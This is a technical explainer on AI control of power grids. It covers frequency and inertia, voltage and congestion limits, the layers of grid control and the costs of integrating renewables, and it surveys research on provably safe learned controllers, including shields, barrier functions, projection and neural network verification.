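# AI control of electricity grids: balancing, renewable integration, safety and reliability

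## How a power grid is kept in balance, and what wind and solar change

AI control of electricity grids means using software that learns from data, or that reasons in language, to help run a power system. Its role may be small, such as predicting tomorrow's demand, or large, such as choosing which plants produce and which lines carry their output. At present, a system operator, the organisation that keeps a transmission grid balanced and within its limits, makes most of the larger decisions from a staffed control room. Older, simpler automation handles events that happen too fast for people to respond. Wind farms, solar panels and batteries make both jobs harder. How much AI could help depends on what each task involves and how much time there is to do it.

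### Frequency, inertia and a lost power station

A grid stores almost no electricity in its wires, so generators must supply what customers are drawing at every moment. In a conventional power station, steam, gas or falling water turns a heavy rotor, and all the rotors on one grid turn in step. *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent, treats such a grid as a single large machine. When customers draw more power than the turbines put in, the rotors give up some of their energy of motion to cover the difference, and they slow down. Frequency, the rate at which the alternating current cycles, falls with them. When supply exceeds demand, frequency rises. It is normally 50 hertz (Hz), or cycles per second, in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. Because frequency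 is practically the same everywhere on a grid, a controller in a remote hydroelectric station can detect a shortage of power by measuring frequency alone.

The tolerable frequency range is narrow. *Inertia and the Power Grid* (Denholm, Mai and colleagues, 2020) explains that in most of the United States, automatic switches begin to cut off customers when frequency falls to 59.5 Hz, less than one per cent below normal. Engineers accept this load shedding to avoid a cascade, in which one automatic disconnection causes the next until a whole region loses power.

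The rotors buy some time. Inertia is the energy stored in spinning generators, and it slows changes in frequency. When a station fails, the surviving rotors give up part of their energy of motion and cover the gap for a few seconds. The initial speed of the fall follows from elementary physics. Stored energy grows with the square of rotational speed, so a rotor that loses one per cent of its speed gives up about two per cent of its energy. Turned around, if the missing power drains a certain fraction of the stored energy each second, frequency drops by half that fraction:

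initial rate of fall = f0 × ΔP / (2 × E)

Here f0 is the normal frequency, ΔP the lost power and E the stored energy. If a 1,000-megawatt (MW) station suddenly disconnects from a 50 Hz grid whose rotors hold 200,000 megawatt-seconds, frequency starts to fall at 50 × 1,000 / (2 × 200,000), or 0.125 Hz per second. With half the stored energy, the rate doubles to 0.25 Hz per second. If nothing slowed the fall, frequency would drop by 0.5 Hz in four seconds in the first case and two in the second.

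Denholm and colleagues work through a similar case at 60 Hz. Thirty identical 1,000 MW stations serve 30,000 MW of demand, and one fails. Each of the other 29 must draw an extra 34 MW from its rotor. Together the rotors store about 115,000 megawatt-seconds of energy, so frequency falls at 0.26 Hz per second and reaches the load-shedding threshold in about two seconds. Many customers' motors draw less power as they slow, which adds about 0.4 seconds. If the grid loses 2,000 MW instead of 1,000, frequency reaches the threshold in about one second.

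No person can notice an alarm, work out its cause and act on it in two seconds, so the controls that protect the grid in that time have to be automatic. Engineers accepted long ago that these controls would act without human approval. The open question is what role AI should have in the slower decisions, which people still make, and in designing the fast controls that people only supervise.

### Limits of place: voltage and congestion

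A grid can be in trouble even when total supply equals total demand, because the equipment that carries power to where it is needed has limited capacity. *Balancing costs*, an explainer from Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO), therefore includes moving electricity safely across the network as part of balancing, along with matching supply and demand.

Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current, is one such local matter. It depends on reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that does no net work but flows back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields of lines, transformers and motors. Reactive power travels poorly over long distances, so an operator needs sources of it in each region, and large spinning generators have traditionally provided it. In May 2026, demand on the British grid was low and fewer of those generators were running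 commercially, so the operator had to pay others to run, most of all in the southwest. NESO's *Monthly Balancing Costs Report* (2026) puts the cost of voltage constraints that month at £34 million, up from £22.1 million in April. Excessive voltage is as dangerous as low voltage, and it drove the cascade that caused the 2025 Iberian blackout.

Congestion, the other local limit, occurs when power flows would exceed what a line or transformer can safely carry. Electricity spreads over every available path, whatever the buyer and seller have agreed, so a sale between two cities can overload a line that runs near neither. Operators must also follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single element. *Transmission Topology Optimization Using Accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) writes this rule as a test. A computer simulates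 each outage on a list, records the highest flow each line would carry in any of them, and compares that figure with the line's limit. A line can fail this test even when its present flow is harmless, because the failure of a neighbouring line would push too much power onto it.

Operators have two main remedies. Redispatch means paying some plants to produce more and others less. A topology action reroutes power by switching lines or the connections inside a substation. It costs almost nothing, but choosing one is difficult because there are so many possibilities. Westerbeck and colleagues cap their list at about eight million configurations for a single substation, and the number of combinations multiplies across substations. Heavy switching also moves the grid away from the densely connected state that operators know best, which is a risk not reflected in fuel costs.

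### The layers of control

Several layers of control share the work, and the time available separates them.

| Layer | Time scale | What it does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection relays | Milliseconds | Disconnect faulty or endangered equipment | Choose the settings in advance |
| Generator and battery response | Seconds | Stops a rise or fall in frequency | Choose the settings and hold enough reserve |
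| Automatic generation control | Seconds to minutes | Brings frequency and exchanges back to plan | Watch, and intervene if needed |
| Dispatch | Minutes | Sets plants' output and relieves congestion | Decide, or supervise an optimiser |
| Unit commitment | Hours to days | Chooses which plants will be running | Decide with the help of forecasts and optimisers |

A protection relay measures current, voltage or frequency at one point and opens a circuit breaker when the reading crosses a setting. After a short circuit, it has to act within roughly a tenth of a second to save the equipment. Most relays have no information about the wider grid, so a cascade can grow even when every device works as intended. One line disconnects, its flow moves to the neighbouring lines and overloads them, and their relays disconnect them too.

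Generators respond next. A governor senses the local frequency and opens or closes the valve that feeds the turbine, much as cruise control adjusts a car's engine. NERC calls governors the front line of frequency control and notes that they act independently of the operator. They can help only if the plant has headroom, meaning it was producing less than its maximum. Headroom is one form of reserve, which is generation, storage or demand that the operator holds ready to correct an imbalance. Governors halt the fall in frequency but leave it steady at a value below normal.

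Automatic generation control closes the remaining gap. A computer in the control room reads meters across the grid every two to six seconds, calculates how far its own area is out of balance, and sends signals to selected plants to raise or lower their output. North American grids outside Texas and Quebec contain many such areas, so each needs a measure of its own share of the problem. That measure is the area control error, or ACE, in megawatts:

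ACE = (NIA − NIS) − 10B × (FA − FS) − IME

NIA is the actual net flow of power out of the area and NIS the scheduled flow, with flows into the area counting as negative. FA and FS are the actual and scheduled frequency. B is the area's frequency bias, the power it owes the common grid for each 0.1 Hz of deviation, which by convention is a negative number; the 10 converts it to megawatts per hertz. IME corrects for errors in the meters and is usually close to zero. (The western grid adds one more term, which corrects clocks that run off the grid's frequency.)

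In an example from NERC, an area with a bias of −50 MW per 0.1 Hz has bought 300 MW from its neighbours, but 310 MW is flowing in, and frequency is slightly high at 60.01 Hz. The first term is −310 + 300 = −10 MW. The second is −10 × (−50) × 0.01 = +5 MW. The ACE is −5 MW, so the area should generate 5 MW more, even though the grid as a whole has a small surplus. The area is taking 10 MW more than it bought, and its duty to help lower the frequency accounts for only 5 MW of that.

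Anyone can check this arithmetic by hand, and an engineer can predict what the controller will do for any set of readings. This is partly why operators let it act without approving each signal. A trained neural network doing the same job would be harder to check and predict.

People become heavily involved at dispatch, which sets the output of individual plants over the following minutes. In the large North American markets, an optimiser recalculates the schedule about every five minutes and operators supervise it, whereas staff in the British control room send many of the instructions themselves. NESO's *Incentives July 2026 Report* (2026) tracks how often those instructions pass over a cheaper alternative, and the "skip rate" for energy balancing was 39% that month. Limits on plants and lines make some skips unavoidable, and others save money over the whole day, so the figure is not a rate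 of human error, but it does show how much dispatch still relies on judgement.

Unit commitment, the slowest layer, is the choice of which plants will run. Many thermal stations need hours to start, so planners rely on forecasts. Their choice also affects the fastest layer, because the plants they commit on Monday afternoon help determine how fast frequency will fall in the first second after a fault on Tuesday. Denholm and colleagues point out that a 1,000 MW generator contributes the same inertia at 600 MW as at full power, but none when it is off.

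### What weather-dependent supply changes

Renewable sources produced 33.8% of the world's electricity in 2025, overtaking coal for the first time in a century, according to *Global Electricity Review 2026* by the energy think tank Ember (2026). Ember puts solar and wind alone at 22% of generation in China and 20% across the OECD countries. The renewable share is higher in the European Union, at half of generation, according to *Key developments in EU electricity and gas markets* (2026) by ACER, the EU's energy regulation agency. In Germany it was 58.8%, including about 47 percentage points from wind and solar, according to the national network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026).

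Most of the new plants are inverter-based resources, meaning solar plants, wind farms and batteries that connect through power electronics. Their response to a disturbance is set by controls and software rather than by the physics of a heavy rotor. They do not automatically add inertia, so the E in the formula above shrinks as they displace conventional stations. Denholm and colleagues caution against treating this as a simple loss. An inverter can detect a change in frequency and respond many times faster than a steam valve, so the same plants that reduce inertia can also reduce the amount a grid needs. Texas has a fairly small grid with a great deal of wind, which supplied 58% of its power at one point in 2019. The grid stayed reliable partly by paying large customers to cut their demand within moments of a drop in frequency. As inverter-based resources replace conventional stations, stability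 depends more on whether thousands of controllers have suitable settings.

Operators must also plan around the weather. In July 2026, NESO's day-ahead forecasts of national demand were off by an average of 813 MW, compared with 525 MW for the same month over the previous five years. The largest error was 4.1 gigawatts (GW), four times the output of the power station lost in the earlier example. Unlike a sudden failure, such an error builds up over hours, so operators can correct it through dispatch, but they need reserve to do so. Wind forecasts were more accurate, with an average error of 3.2% of capacity, though high pressure kept the winds light and steady that month. Even so, the forecast for one half-hour was off by 3.9 GW. NESO attributes part of the demand error to failing computer systems and names solar power as the largest influence on the rest. Its newer solar models work well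 under clear or fully overcast skies, but less well when conditions are changing.

Solar is also hard to manage because much of it sits on roofs and in small fields, on local networks that the system operator cannot see directly. In the control room, its output appears as lower demand. The lowest demand on the British grid in July 2026 was 12.9 GW, around midday on the 12th, the day solar output reached a peak of 15.8 GW. When visible demand is lower, fewer conventional generators are on the system, and the operator then pays some of them to run to support voltage and inertia. Voltage costs rose by £6.5 million that month to £40.8 million. The operator also cannot see or instruct home batteries, car chargers and heat pumps individually.

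The largest costs come from the distance between generation and demand. German wind farms stand mainly in the north and offshore, while much of the demand is in the west and south. The wholesale market treats Germany and Luxembourg as one zone, in which any plant can sell to any customer regardless of bottlenecks, and system operators then have to correct the outcome where the grid cannot carry the power. In 2025 these corrections totalled 30,319 gigawatt-hours and cost about €3.07 billion, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Congestion management in Q4 2025 and the full year 2025* (2026). Operators curtailed 3.5% of renewable output, and the volume of solar curtailment nearly doubled. Local networks, rather than the transmission grid, caused about 35% of the renewable curtailment, up from 26% a year earlier, so the problem is spreading to places with less monitoring. In June 2026 the transmission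 operators forecast annual costs of €4.58 billion in 2027 and €4.87 billion from 2029 (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026).

Other countries face similar costs, though definitions differ enough to make comparisons unreliable. EU operators spent €4.3 billion on relieving congestion in 2024, according to ACER's *Transmission capacities for cross-zonal electricity trade and grid congestion management*. In Britain, wind-farm constraint costs had reached £1.51 billion by early October 2026, already more than in all of 2025, according to an estimate by the supplier Octopus Energy reported in *Cost of switching off wind farms passes £1.5bn, topping 2025 total* (Young, 2026). *UK Wind Curtailment Costs Pass £1 Billion in 2026* (Harper, 2026) uses a broader official series and gives £1.383 billion by 8 August, 37% more than in the same period a year before. Stronger winds and line closures for construction work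 explain part of that rise. In the United States, the Washington think tank CSIS puts congestion costs at more than $20 billion a year in *AI for the Grid*.

Better software could probably save only part of these totals. Of Germany's €3.07 billion, €952 million went on keeping reserve plants available, which the grid operators pay whether or not the plants run. New lines also do things that software cannot. Output from German offshore wind rose from 6.7 to 9.7 terawatt-hours between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, yet redispatch of those wind farms fell by around a quarter, which the Bundesnetzagentur attributes partly to grid expansion. Software can get more out of existing lines while new ones are being built.

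### Four kinds of software and three ways to use it

People often use "AI for the grid" to mean quite different programs, which fail in different ways. A forecasting model predicts a quantity such as demand or wind output. NESO, for instance, is rebuilding its national demand forecasts with machine learning. A forecasting model takes no action on the grid, but a bad forecast can leave the operator with too little reserve.

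An optimiser searches for the best decision according to a mathematical model of the grid and a stated goal, such as the lowest cost. Westerbeck and colleagues built one for topology actions. It randomly changes a set of switching plans, keeps the promising ones, and tests tens of thousands of candidates per second on a simplified model of power flow. A slower, more exact calculation then checks a selection of them. The optimiser is limited by its model, so it cannot account for a danger that its designers left out.

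A reinforcement learning controller instead learns by trial and reward, usually in a simulator. Afterwards it responds almost instantly because the heavy computing is already done. Westerbeck and colleagues note that the situation on the grid has to match the training data. Engineers call a mismatch distribution shift, and it is likely on a grid that gains new solar plants every week.

A language-model agent is a large language model that plans steps and calls software tools, such as a power-flow solver, to carry out a task. It can take a request in ordinary words and do work for which nobody has written a dedicated program. It can also misread the request, or run the right tool on the wrong data and report the result fluently.

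Any of these programs can run in any of three modes, and switching modes may not require changing the program. In shadow mode, the software makes decisions using live data, but staff only record them and compare them with what the operators did. Because the software's decisions are never carried out, its mistakes do no harm, but staff also can't observe how the grid would have responded.

In advisory mode, the software recommends and a person decides. This protects the grid only if the person has time to examine the recommendation and grounds to refuse it. Planners at two European system operators are evaluating the topology optimiser in this mode. Manual topology planning takes about 45 minutes in Germany, and Belgian operators aim for less than 30, so Westerbeck and colleagues allowed the optimiser at most 15. They left the checks on short circuits and on stability during a disturbance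 to the human planners, who must complete them in the remaining time.

In closed-loop control, the software's decisions take effect without a person approving each one. Automatic generation control already works this way, but machine-learning software has mostly had less direct control over the grid. In International Energy Agency surveys cited by CSIS, 23% of grid operators reported using AI in daily operations such as demand forecasting, and for critical decisions they preferred to use software only for advice.

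## What can be proved about a learning controller

Engineers can check the formula for automatic generation control by hand, but a neural network can contain thousands of adjustable numbers, and nobody can predict its behaviour by inspecting them. Tests help, but they cover only the situations that somebody included. Researchers have therefore tried to prove mathematically that a learned controller has a given property in every situation of a stated kind, and have succeeded in several cases. Each proof is about a model of the grid, so it applies to the real grid only as far as the model is accurate.

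### Why a good average is not a guarantee

Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, sets out the control problem in its standard form. The state s(t) describes the grid at step t: line loadings, generator outputs, demand and switch positions. The controller picks an action a(t), such as opening a line. A disturbance w(t), such as a drop in wind or a failed line, arrives whatever the controller does. Together they produce the next state:

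s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t), w(t))

The hard limits are

ρℓ(s(t)) ≤ 1 for every line ℓ

where ρℓ is the flow on a line divided by the most it can safely carry. Limits on voltage and frequency take the same form.

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy, the rule that turns states into actions, to maximise the expected sum of future rewards. Because this is an average, a policy can score well even if it occasionally causes a disaster. Suppose a switching action saves €1,000 each time, but once in a million uses it causes a blackout that costs €500 million. The expected loss is €500 per use, which is less than the saving, so a learner that maximises the average will keep using the action. A penalty ten times larger would make the expected loss exceed the saving, but the learner can learn from a blackout only if one occurs in training, and there is a 90% chance that none occurs in 100,000 trials.

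Many designs put the grid's operating limits into the reward. *LLM-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-in-the-Loop Calibration* (Tu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) subtracts weighted penalties for overloaded lines, out-of-range voltages and excessive changes in output. It then adds a score from a large language model, which compares the outcome with operating rules written in plain language. Human experts correct questionable scores. This made the policy safer on test grids of 30 and 118 buses (points where lines, generators or customers connect). However, the policy still learns to weigh violations against other parts of the reward, so violations remain possible.

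Training on a reward cannot by itself guarantee how a controller will behave, so researchers restrict the controller's structure, check each action before it takes effect, correct the network's output, or search the trained network for its worst-case behavior.

### Frequency controllers that are stable by construction

A battery or solar inverter can measure the local frequency and adjust its power within a fraction of a second. Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, asked which responses are safe to learn. They start from the swing equation, which describes how frequency moves at each bus i:

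Mi × dωi/dt = pi − Di ωi − ui(ωi) − Σj Bij sin(θi − θj)

Here ωi is the deviation from normal frequency at bus i, Mi is the inertia, pi is the net power fed in at the bus, and Di is the natural damping from generators and motors. The controller withdraws power ui, which depends only on ωi. The last term is the power that flows to neighbouring buses, which depends on the strength of each line, Bij, and on the difference between the voltage angles θ at its two ends. Each angle θi changes at the rate ωi.

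The equation behaves like a set of weights joined by springs. After a disturbance the weights swing, and the grid is stable if the swinging dies away. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov's method proves this without solving the equation. It looks for a quantity V, similar to energy, that is lowest at the resting point and always falls elsewhere. Take V as the energy of motion, ½ Σ Mi (ωi − ω*)², plus the energy stored in the "springs", where ω* is the deviation at which the grid settles. Substituting the swing equation cancels the flows between buses and leaves

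dV/dt = −Σ Di (ωi − ω*)² − Σ (ωi − ω*) × (ui(ωi) − ui(ω*))

The first sum can only drain energy. In the second, suppose ui always rises with ωi. Whenever frequency is above ω*, the controller withdraws more power than it would at ω*, and whenever frequency is below, it withdraws less. The two brackets then have the same sign, their product is never negative, and the controller too can only drain energy. A controller whose response dips somewhere could make the product negative and feed the swing. (Cui and colleagues add a small further term to V to show that the swing dies away exponentially.)

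They then build a neural network whose curve cannot dip. The curve is made of straight segments joined end to end, and the way the network stores its weights makes a negative slope impossible. The proof therefore holds whatever shape the curve takes in training. However, *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025) notes that monotone networks of this kind are harder to train than ordinary ones.

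On a 39-bus model of the New England grid, Cui and colleagues also trained a network without the restriction. Its training loss converged normally, but the network produced large oscillations in simulation. Training had covered only a finite number of trajectories, which did not include the unstable ones. The restricted network was stable, and its costs were about 11% lower than those of the best straight-line response, the type conventional governors use.

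The guarantee is unusually broad, holding for most line strengths and layouts. However, it assumes that lines have no losses, voltages are constant and the controller responds instantly. It also applies only if the angle between neighbouring buses starts and stays below 90 degrees. Losses are particularly difficult to include because no formula for V exists for a grid that has them. *Lyapunov-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Power System Transient Stability* (2021) trains a second network to approximate V and penalises actions that make it rise, which improves results but brings back the weakness of penalties. *Learning-Augmented Primal-Dual Control Design for Secondary Frequency Regulation* (Yu, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) extends the proofs to the slower control that returns frequency to its normal value.

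A proof of stability also does not guarantee that frequency stays within safe limits. A stable grid returns to rest after a disturbance, but its frequency may first dip below the load-shedding threshold. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (Kamal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller intended to ensure both stability and safe frequencies, using wind turbines on a small diesel-wind grid of 33 nodes. An optimiser first calculates offline how the turbines should respond to many sampled disturbances so that frequency stays within limits. A neural network then learns to copy those responses, under constraints that guarantee stability on a simplified linear model. Stability is proved for that model, but the network learns the frequency limits only from the examples. The abstract describes frequency as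 always within its bounds, while the list of contributions describes it as "close to" them, which is the safer description.

### The counterpart for voltage

Voltage control on local networks allows a similar proof with simpler arithmetic. Dong and Cui (2026), in *Decentralized Gain Learning for Voltage Control via Local Trajectory Convolution*, use a standard linear approximation in which a matrix X gives the change in voltage at each bus for each unit of reactive power. Every inverter measures its own voltage and corrects its reactive power by K times the deviation, where K is its gain. The deviation at the next step is then

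next deviation = (1 − XK) × present deviation

so it shrinks whenever K lies between 0 and 2/X. (For many buses the condition is 0 < K < 2X⁻¹, in the sense used for matrices.) Take one bus with X = 0.1, for which the gain must stay below 20. With K = 15, a voltage 4% too high becomes 2% too low, then 1% too high, and settles. With K = 25, it becomes 6% too low, then 9% too high, and keeps growing.

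Dong and Cui let each bus tune its own gain, and they prove that a bus can compute the right direction of change for the whole network from its own voltage record. In a 30-day simulation of a 33-bus network, voltages were more than 5% from normal for 0.9 minutes a day, compared with 20.8 minutes under fixed gains. The tuning needs no grid model, but the stability proof does because the permitted range for K depends on X. The proof also limits deviations only to some multiple of the disturbance, so voltages can still go beyond 5%, as they did in the simulation.

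*Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (2021) sought to prove stability for controllers that use local measurements, because earlier work had often checked it only by simulation. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure*, show that controllers that exchange measurements need to be monotone only as a group, so one may respond in the "wrong" direction if the others compensate. They tested this on a 49-bus model of a university campus with 13 solar plants. Their proof covers any starting point for the linear model, but only some region around the resting point for the true equations. They leave the size of that region to future work.

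### Safety shields and the one-step blind spot

A proof about the controller's shape is of little use for topology actions, where the choice is between separate switch positions and there is no curve to constrain. A safety shield leaves the controller alone and checks what it proposes. In Malik's version, the shield simulates the proposed action ã for one step and accepts it if

max over all lines of ρℓ(f(s(t), ã)) ≤ ρmax

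with ρmax usually set to 1. Otherwise it substitutes the acceptable action that differs from ã in the fewest control changes, drawn from a short list prepared in advance.

Suppose the most heavily loaded line is at 0.92 of its limit, and the policy proposes two switching operations at once. In simulation, they bring the line to 1.04, so the shield rejects the proposal. The first operation alone would bring the line to 0.97, and doing nothing would leave it at 0.92. Both are acceptable, but the shield carries out the first operation because this differs from the proposal by one change, while doing nothing differs by two. This leaves a smaller margin on the line than doing nothing would.

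Malik describes this protection as independent of the policy's quality. That is correct for the step being checked, because good and bad policies face the same check. But the formula covers only one step ahead, and some actions cause harm later than that.

Consider a town supplied by three identical lines, each with a limit of 100 MW. Demand is 180 MW, so each line carries 60 MW. The policy proposes opening one line to relieve congestion elsewhere. The other two would then carry 90 MW each, or 0.90 of their limit, so the shield accepts. By the next step, demand has risen to 210 MW, and the two lines carry 105 MW each. Closing the third line would solve the problem, but suppose its switch can't operate again for several steps. A local power station can add only 6 MW in one step, which reduces the loading to 1.02. Unless the operator cuts off customers, every available action breaks a limit,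 so the shield's formula, which selects the closest safe action, has no solution.

The shield worked as designed at both steps. The mistake was to treat "within limits" as if it meant "safe". A better test uses a set C of recoverable states. Every state in C is within limits, and for each one there is at least one action that leads back into C under every disturbance on an agreed list W:

for every s in C, there is an action a such that f(s, a, w) is in C for every w in W

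A shield that admits only actions leading into C always has at least one action it can admit, as long as W includes every disturbance that occurs. In the example, if W includes a 30 MW rise in demand, the state with two lines at 0.90 is outside C, so the shield would have blocked the opening of the line.

C is hard to find because one substation can have millions of configurations, and C depends on combinations of them together with demand, generator output and waiting times. A practical substitute is to accept an action only if a simulated fallback plan keeps the grid within limits for the next several steps. This check would have caught the error here, but it doesn't prove that the grid will stay within limits after the plan ends or during a disturbance that nobody simulated. Respecting the N-1 rule would also mean repeating the simulation for the loss of each element.

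It is unclear how large a grid Malik's shield has been tested on. The larger test grid has 118 buses in one passage, but 59 lines and 37 loads in another. A connected grid of 118 buses needs at least 117 lines, so the test grid was probably much smaller. How well shielded policies perform in such tests is separate from what the shield guarantees.

### Barrier functions for fast control

Continuous quantities such as frequency permit a different kind of check, which limits how quickly the grid may approach a boundary. A control barrier function h is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The controller must satisfy

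dh/dt ≥ −α × h

where α is a chosen constant. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. At the edge it may not fall at all, so the grid cannot cross. A filter enforces the rule by making the smallest change to the controller's output that satisfies it.

In the earlier 60 Hz example, frequency falls at 0.26 Hz per second after the loss of 1,000 MW, and load shedding begins at 59.5 Hz. If h is the distance to that threshold and α is 0.5 per second, the rule allows frequency to fall at 0.2 Hz per second at 59.9 Hz, but at only 0.05 Hz per second at 59.6 Hz. By then, the inverters and governors together must be replacing about 810 of the missing 1,000 MW. If they lack that much headroom, no filter can satisfy the rule.

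The exact filter also requires a central computer and a model of the whole grid, which Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026) consider impractical. Their paper, *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*, derives versions that run in each inverter, using only local estimates of frequency and its rate of change. These versions follow the exact filter with some lag and error, and the proof bounds the difference. The guarantee is now an estimate of how far frequency might cross the limit, rather than proof that it never will. This is less simple, but more useful to an engineer who has to choose a margin. The paper tests the filters in a detailed simulation of the 39-bus grid.

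Adding a filter to a stable controller can make the system circle endlessly, drift without bound or settle in the wrong place, even while it stays within the safe region. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) point out this problem in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* and propose tuning the controller and filter together. In their obstacle-avoidance tests, this could remove the unwanted resting points. They worked with linear systems, which are simpler than a whole grid.

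### Projecting a dispatch onto the feasible set

Dispatch differs because the software produces a whole schedule at once. AC optimal power flow means finding the cheapest generator settings that satisfy the equations of alternating current and every operating limit. Exact solvers are slow, so researchers train neural networks to imitate them. The network's answer is usually close to the right one, but even a small error can overload a line.

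Projection moves such an answer back inside the limits. *Real-Time Neural Distributed Energy Resources Dispatch with Feasibility Guarantees* (2026) does this along a straight line between the network's output, fNN, and a point fIP already known to lie inside all the limits:

corrected output = fIP + κ × (fNN − fIP), with κ between 0 and 1

The method finds a suitable κ by repeatedly halving the range it searches. Suppose the network sets a battery to 8 MW, the known safe setting is 2 MW, and anything above 6.2 MW overloads a cable. The method first tries κ = 0.5, which gives 5 MW and is acceptable, then 0.75, which gives 6.5 MW and overloads the cable, then 0.625, and so on towards 0.7. It keeps only values that pass the check, so it always ends with an acceptable schedule, though perhaps not the cheapest. Most of the effort goes into finding fIP quickly, which the method does using a simplified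 set of limits that lies entirely within the true limits.

Other designs build the correction into the network so that training accounts for it. According to *Unsupervised Learning for AC Optimal Power Flow with Fast Physics-Aware Layer* (2026), these built-in layers enforce feasibility more reliably than training penalties, which don't guarantee it, but often make training much slower. *Scaling Up Nonlinear Constraint Enforcement in Neural Networks via Adaptive Screening* (2026) reduces this slowdown on a 118-bus grid by correcting only for lines near their limits. With one setting, each correction step used an average of 21.5 of the 372 line-flow constraints.

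All these methods guarantee that one schedule satisfies the constraints in the program, to within a numerical tolerance. If the program omits the N-1 rule, the guarantee does not cover it. The guarantee also does not cover the transition from the old schedule to the new one. *Power Grid Topology Control* (Han, Xu and Hill, 2026) treats that transition as a separate problem for switching, because a grid can be sound before and after a change and still suffer a disturbance during it.

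### Verifying a finished network

Formal verification analyzes a trained network without changing it. It searches for the largest violation the network could cause across a fixed range of inputs, including inputs that tests would miss.

A toy network shows the principle. Let x be a number between −1 and 1 that represents demand, and let the network predict a line's loading as

0.85 + 0.1 × max(x, 0) + 0.1 × max(−x, 0)

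Each "max" term is one neuron and can reach 1. Adding the two maxima gives an upper bound of 1.05, which is over the limit. But the neurons cannot both be active, so the true maximum is 0.95, and the simple calculation has failed to prove that the output stays within the limit. Splitting the range at zero fixes this, because one neuron is inactive in each half and both halves give 0.95. Modern tools use tighter bounds, which would settle this case without a split, but they also split the range when their bounds are too loose. With thousands of neurons, the splitting may not finish in the time available. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026), which uses such a tool to find regions that an AI-controlled system provably never leaves, lists true, false and "unknown" as the possible results for each query.

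Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, have taken this furthest, on grids of 57 to 793 buses. They also add the calculated worst case to the training objective, so the network learns to reduce it. They report the first complete verification of all operating limits for networks of this size, meaning a certified ceiling on how far each limit could be broken. That ceiling is often above zero. For one of their two designs, the extra training cut the worst generator voltage violation to zero on the 118-bus grid and to at most 0.1 of nominal voltage on the others. A violation of 0.1 is serious where the whole permitted voltage band is only 0.1 wide, as in Dong and Cui's test.

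Their two designs also show a trade-off between balancing supply and demand exactly and verifying every limit. One network predicts generator settings and leaves a conventional solver to calculate the flows. Supply and demand then balance exactly, but the verification tool cannot analyze the solver, so the certificate covers only the generators. The other network predicts the voltage at every bus, and a formula then gives the flows. All of this network's limits can be checked, and it runs thousands of times faster than an exact solver, but its schedules do not quite balance. Giraud and colleagues accept a mismatch of up to 1% across the system, which would be 300 MW on a grid with 30,000 MW of demand.

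### What happens when the assumptions fail

We can use the voltage example to calculate the effect of a wrong assumption. With X = 0.1 and K = 15, the multiplier 1 − XK is −0.5 and the controller is comfortably stable. If the grid model is wrong and X is really 0.15, the multiplier is −1.25, and each correction leaves the voltage further off than before.

Stale measurements have a similar effect. If the controller uses a reading that is one step old, the condition for stability tightens from K < 20 to K < 10, so a gain of 15 is unstable even with a perfect model. Neighbouring controllers can also destabilise each other. Suppose two identical inverters on nearby buses each move their own voltage by 0.1 and their neighbour's by 0.08. Either one is stable alone at K = 15, but when both correct the same deviation, the effective X is 0.18 and the multiplier is −1.7. A proof that covers all the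 controllers together accounts for this interaction, unlike separate certificates for each product.

Shields have the same weaknesses. If a line's true loading is 0.97 but the last reading was 0.92, an action that adds 0.05 passes the check at 0.97 and takes the line to 1.02. Even with perfect data, two shields can cause the same overload on a line at 0.92 if each approves a 0.05 increase at the same moment, because each checks its own action as if nothing else will change. Setting ρmax to 0.95 would prevent both failures but would also block some useful actions, so safe and useful control depends as much on the choice of margin as on the proof.

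Some researchers account for such errors in their proofs. Yuan and colleagues treat noise and communication delays as bounded errors and prove that these degrade their voltage controller gradually rather than making it collapse. By contrast, *Model-Free Power System Stability Enhancement with Dissipativity-Based Neural Control* (2025) leaves out measurement noise and assumes that a central controller receives the frequency and angle of every relevant inverter. Its results are therefore little evidence of how the controller would perform on a grid with missing or corrupted data.

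Changes to the grid affect the methods unequally. The frequency proof of Cui and colleagues still holds when the layout changes, provided the grid still has a resting point within the angle limits. The voltage proofs need a new X. The certificates of Giraud and colleagues apply to one layout, with each load between 60% and 100% of its nominal value, so they no longer apply once a line is opened. In *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis*, Han, Xu and Zhang (2025) address this by building a stability function from small networks that they reuse as the grid changes.

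Inertia also changes as operators start and stop conventional plants. Because the energy V depends on inertia, a sudden change in inertia changes V, and the basic argument no longer proves that V falls steadily. Srivastava, Hidalgo-Gonzalez and Cortés (2022) found a single controller that is provably stable as inertia switches between levels (*Learning Invariant Stabilizing Controllers for Frequency Regulation under Variable Inertia*). They had to make it linear, which gives up much of the flexibility that makes learning attractive, and they tested it on a 12-bus network.

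### Does layered protection make up for the gaps?

Grid engineers can reasonably reply that no single device on a grid has to be perfect. Malik notes that grid operation is already layered, with people making strategic decisions while protection systems and feasibility checks enforce physical limits. If a learned controller makes a bad choice, an operator may correct it, governors will resist the change in frequency, and relays will disconnect equipment before it burns. On this view, a controller with an incomplete proof is acceptable because other layers limit the damage.

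The argument is strongest when the layers fail independently. If the controller proposes a dangerous action once in 100 decisions and the shield misses one dangerous action in 100, the two failures coincide once in 10,000 decisions. But a shield often uses the same grid model and measurements as the controller it checks. If a wrong line rating in that model makes a dangerous action look safe, the shield will pass the action for the same reason the controller chose it, and so will add almost no protection.

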